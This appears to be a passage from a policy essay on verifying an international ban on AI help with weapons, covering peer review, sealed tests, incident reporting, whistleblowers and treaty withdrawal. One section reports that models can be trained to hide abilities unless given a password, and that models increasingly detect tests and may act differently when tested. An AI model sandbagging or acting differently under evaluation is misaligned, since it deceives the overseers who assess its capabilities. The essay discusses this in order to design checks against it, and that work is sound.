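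Outside organisations could make these reports more useful. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* proposes that they develop practical tools for reporting and compare how well different countries carry out the Biological Weapons Convention. The same groups could do this for AI laws.

Peer review of money-laundering rules is more demanding. The Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments founded in 1989, sends officials from other countries to read a member's laws and interview its police, regulators and bankers. The officials rate the laws and, separately, how well they work in practice. The group may publicly list countries that do badly, and foreign banks then treat customers there with more suspicion. This pressure doesn't depend on a treaty or a Security Council vote.

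The same method relies on documents and interviews, so it would suit the duties to pass laws and make developers run tests. The penalty could follow the Beijing scientists' proposal to open markets only to countries whose rules meet a common standard. A known weakness of money-laundering reviews is that officials learn to prepare for the review instead of catching launderers. The United States and China would also face the most scrutiny here, and they could do far more damage to the other members than they could suffer from any list.

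### Sensitive questions and hidden abilities

Sharing test questions with a rival government might reveal which pathogens a country fears or where its defences are weak, besides giving attackers hints. Hacking tests are easier to share, because a simulated company network with planted flaws reveals little, as long as real companies don't still have the same flaws.

Tests may also miss what a model can do. Its developer could train it to answer badly unless the user types a password. Researchers have built models like this and found that a little further training usually brings the hidden ability back. Tests can mislead even when no one intends to deceive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a good result may reflect how a model behaves when it detects a test.

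Letting inspectors retrain models would help with all of these problems. Inspectors who can only chat with a model may be fooled about what it knows, and retraining it would give them a much better chance of finding out. Developers will resist giving that access, because anyone who can retrain a model could perhaps also copy it.

### Checks that could work

**A shared test set.** The two sides could agree on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones, and each could run them on its own companies' models. To discourage false reports, the other side could pick some questions at random and ask to see them run again. Suppose a developer falsified 100 of 1,000 answers. A random check of 50 would miss all the false ones only about 0.5% of the time. If only 20 were false, the check would miss them all about a third of the time, but they would change the score by just two percentage points.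 Random checks wouldn't catch a model trained to do badly, so the retraining described above would still be necessary.

**Joint tests by national institutes.** In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including their biological abilities. A wider network of national institutes has run joint exercises since then, but it began without China, so a worldwide check would need a different arrangement. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods could lead to one. The US-China incident channel can't do this checking in its current form because it is mainly a line between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with no standing technical staff, according to Yang (2026), *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*.

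**Sealed tests that reveal only a score.** These would protect the developer's model and the tester's questions at the same time:

1. The developer encrypts a copy of its model, and the foreign institute encrypts its questions.
2. Both sides load their files into a small computer that engineers from each country have inspected.
3. Security features in the chips confirm that only the agreed program is running.
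4. The program unlocks the files, puts the questions to the model and marks the answers.
5. It releases the score and erases everything else.

The developer would then have to show that the model in the box is the one it sells, for example by comparing both systems' answers to randomly chosen harmless questions.

Software could easily mark multiple-choice answers, but long answers would need an AI judge that both sides trust. Chinese officials might also distrust American chips. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with chip-based checks. Their scheme has to cover whole data centres, but a weapons test needs one small machine that guards from both countries could watch. Weapons tests are therefore one of the more promising places to start.

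The duty to report break-ins by AI agents could extend to attempts to get weapons help and serious failures of safeguards. Other countries could check some of these reports, since a victim knows when it found an intruder and when the developer's government called, so it could tell if a report was late. A country with a large AI industry that reported no incidents for a year would look careless or dishonest rather than safe. For this to work, companies must be better off reporting failures promptly than hiding them.

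**Protected whistleblowers.** Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes are simple enough to start now, and would keep the reports narrow and private. The programmes' success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Russia arrested the chemist Vil Mirzayanov in 1992 after he revealed its Novichok work, and tried him in secret before dropping the case. A treaty should let staff report directly to an international body, override company secrecy agreements, and commit other members to give whistleblowers refuge. Employees of a commercial laboratory might then take the risk of reporting, though few army scientists would.

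Governments could start building several of these checks without a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that many such methods also work for domestic rules, so a regulator that sets up sealed tests for its own companies could then offer the same tests to other countries.

### The American plan to verify the biological treaty

In September 2025, President Trump proposed enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". That system would use AI to look for biological weapons, not to check whether AI systems help people make them.

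Fluegel (2025) writes that the proposal was surprising because Washington had resisted verification since 2001, and that Russia called it "brilliant". Fluegel also warns that AI would not be a panacea. But the White House published no plan. SIPRI records that American diplomats invited other countries to join the initiative at a UN committee that autumn. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* reports that they submitted no paper to the treaty's working group in December.

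The United States held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December instead, with speakers from four departments. Its flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first question for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, said that AI could help governments complete their yearly declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supplies and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph, and did not connect it to AI there. The Trench reports that the speakers then avoided questions about how AI would be made reliable enough for the task.

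Nothing published since suggests that a verification system exists. The draft report before the working group would create a new group to develop verification measures, possibly including binding ones. According to CBW Events, the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in August 2026, although it had promised to lead on enforcement.

AI could still help the treaty's parties in modest ways. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI can't create a verification regime that the parties have not accepted, but could help them collect and compare information. NTI recommends using AI to spot signs of illicit work and is preparing a pilot. Software that reads thousands of scientific papers and purchase records might flag a laboratory worth asking about, but only if the laboratory published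 its work or bought its equipment openly.

### After a breach

The response to an apparent violation should depend on whether the government is at fault. If a chatbot gives a stranger a dangerous answer, the government is at fault only if it failed to require safeguards or ignored the problem. Another party to the ban could ask for an explanation, then a joint test, and go public only if the government's answers were poor.

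Under the general law of treaties, a serious breach can entitle the other parties to suspend their own obligations. That remedy doesn't work here, because no sensible government would let its own companies help poisoners just because another country had stopped policing its chatbots. A better penalty would be to keep the offender's models out of members' markets, or to take away its vote in the treaty body, as the OPCW's members did to Syria in 2021. The offender's public laboratories should keep their access to models for vaccine work, since they did nothing wrong.

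In the most serious cases, governments would go to the Security Council, as the older weapons treaties provide. The Council is poorly placed to judge cases that involve a permanent member. In 2022 Russia asked it to investigate claims that the United States was running a military biological programme in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia, ten members abstained, and the United States, Britain and France voted against. Finke expects great powers to keep an AI agreement mainly for the sake of their reputations, and a damaged reputation may be the worst consequence a powerful state faces for breaking these bans.

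### Leaving the treaty

If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party generally can't leave unless the others agree or a right to leave is implied. Most governments would not sign on those terms. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended it a day before it took effect, and announced in 2003 that it needed only one more day's notice to leave. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal, so it is disputed whether North Korea has left, despite the withdrawal clause.

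For a cap on training, Finke proposes four months' notice of withdrawal, because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data centre. Most of the 86 agreements he cites require longer. A ban on weapons help would also need a longer period, because a company in the departing country could publish a hazardous model the day after the treaty stops applying, and other governments need time before then to warn DNA suppliers and negotiate. A year would be reasonable. The clause should also say that if a country suspends its notice, the full period starts again when it resumes.

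A government that withdrew would still be bound by the biological and chemical weapons conventions and Resolution 1540. But it would no longer have the newer duties, such as testing models and admitting reviewers, which are the ones that can prevent a dangerous release.

### What can be checked now

| Duty | Evidence available now | What rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Pass and enforce laws | The laws, the responsible agency, its replies to foreign requests | Whether officials would prosecute a favoured company |
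| Make developers test | Published results; outside reviews if the company agrees | Whether testers tried hard to bring out hidden abilities |
| Keep safeguards working | Refusals on public services | Versions for governments and vetted customers |
| Withhold dangerous open models | What a model can do, once it is public | Whether anyone checked before release |
| Keep no secret weapons model | Occasional defectors and intelligence | Almost everything |

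The more a government could gain by cheating, the more proof others need that it is complying. A government that secretly let its companies help terrorists would endanger its own citizens and gain almost nothing, so legal reviews and spot checks are probably enough for the first four duties. A government might think a secret weapons programme is worth the risk, and checks on those programmes are the weakest.

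The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, but Richard Guthrie of CBW Events gives it much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. The Soviet Union still cheated on a huge scale while the treaty was in force. For secret government AI models, a new ban would offer about the same protection as that treaty did, and governments should sign it knowing that.
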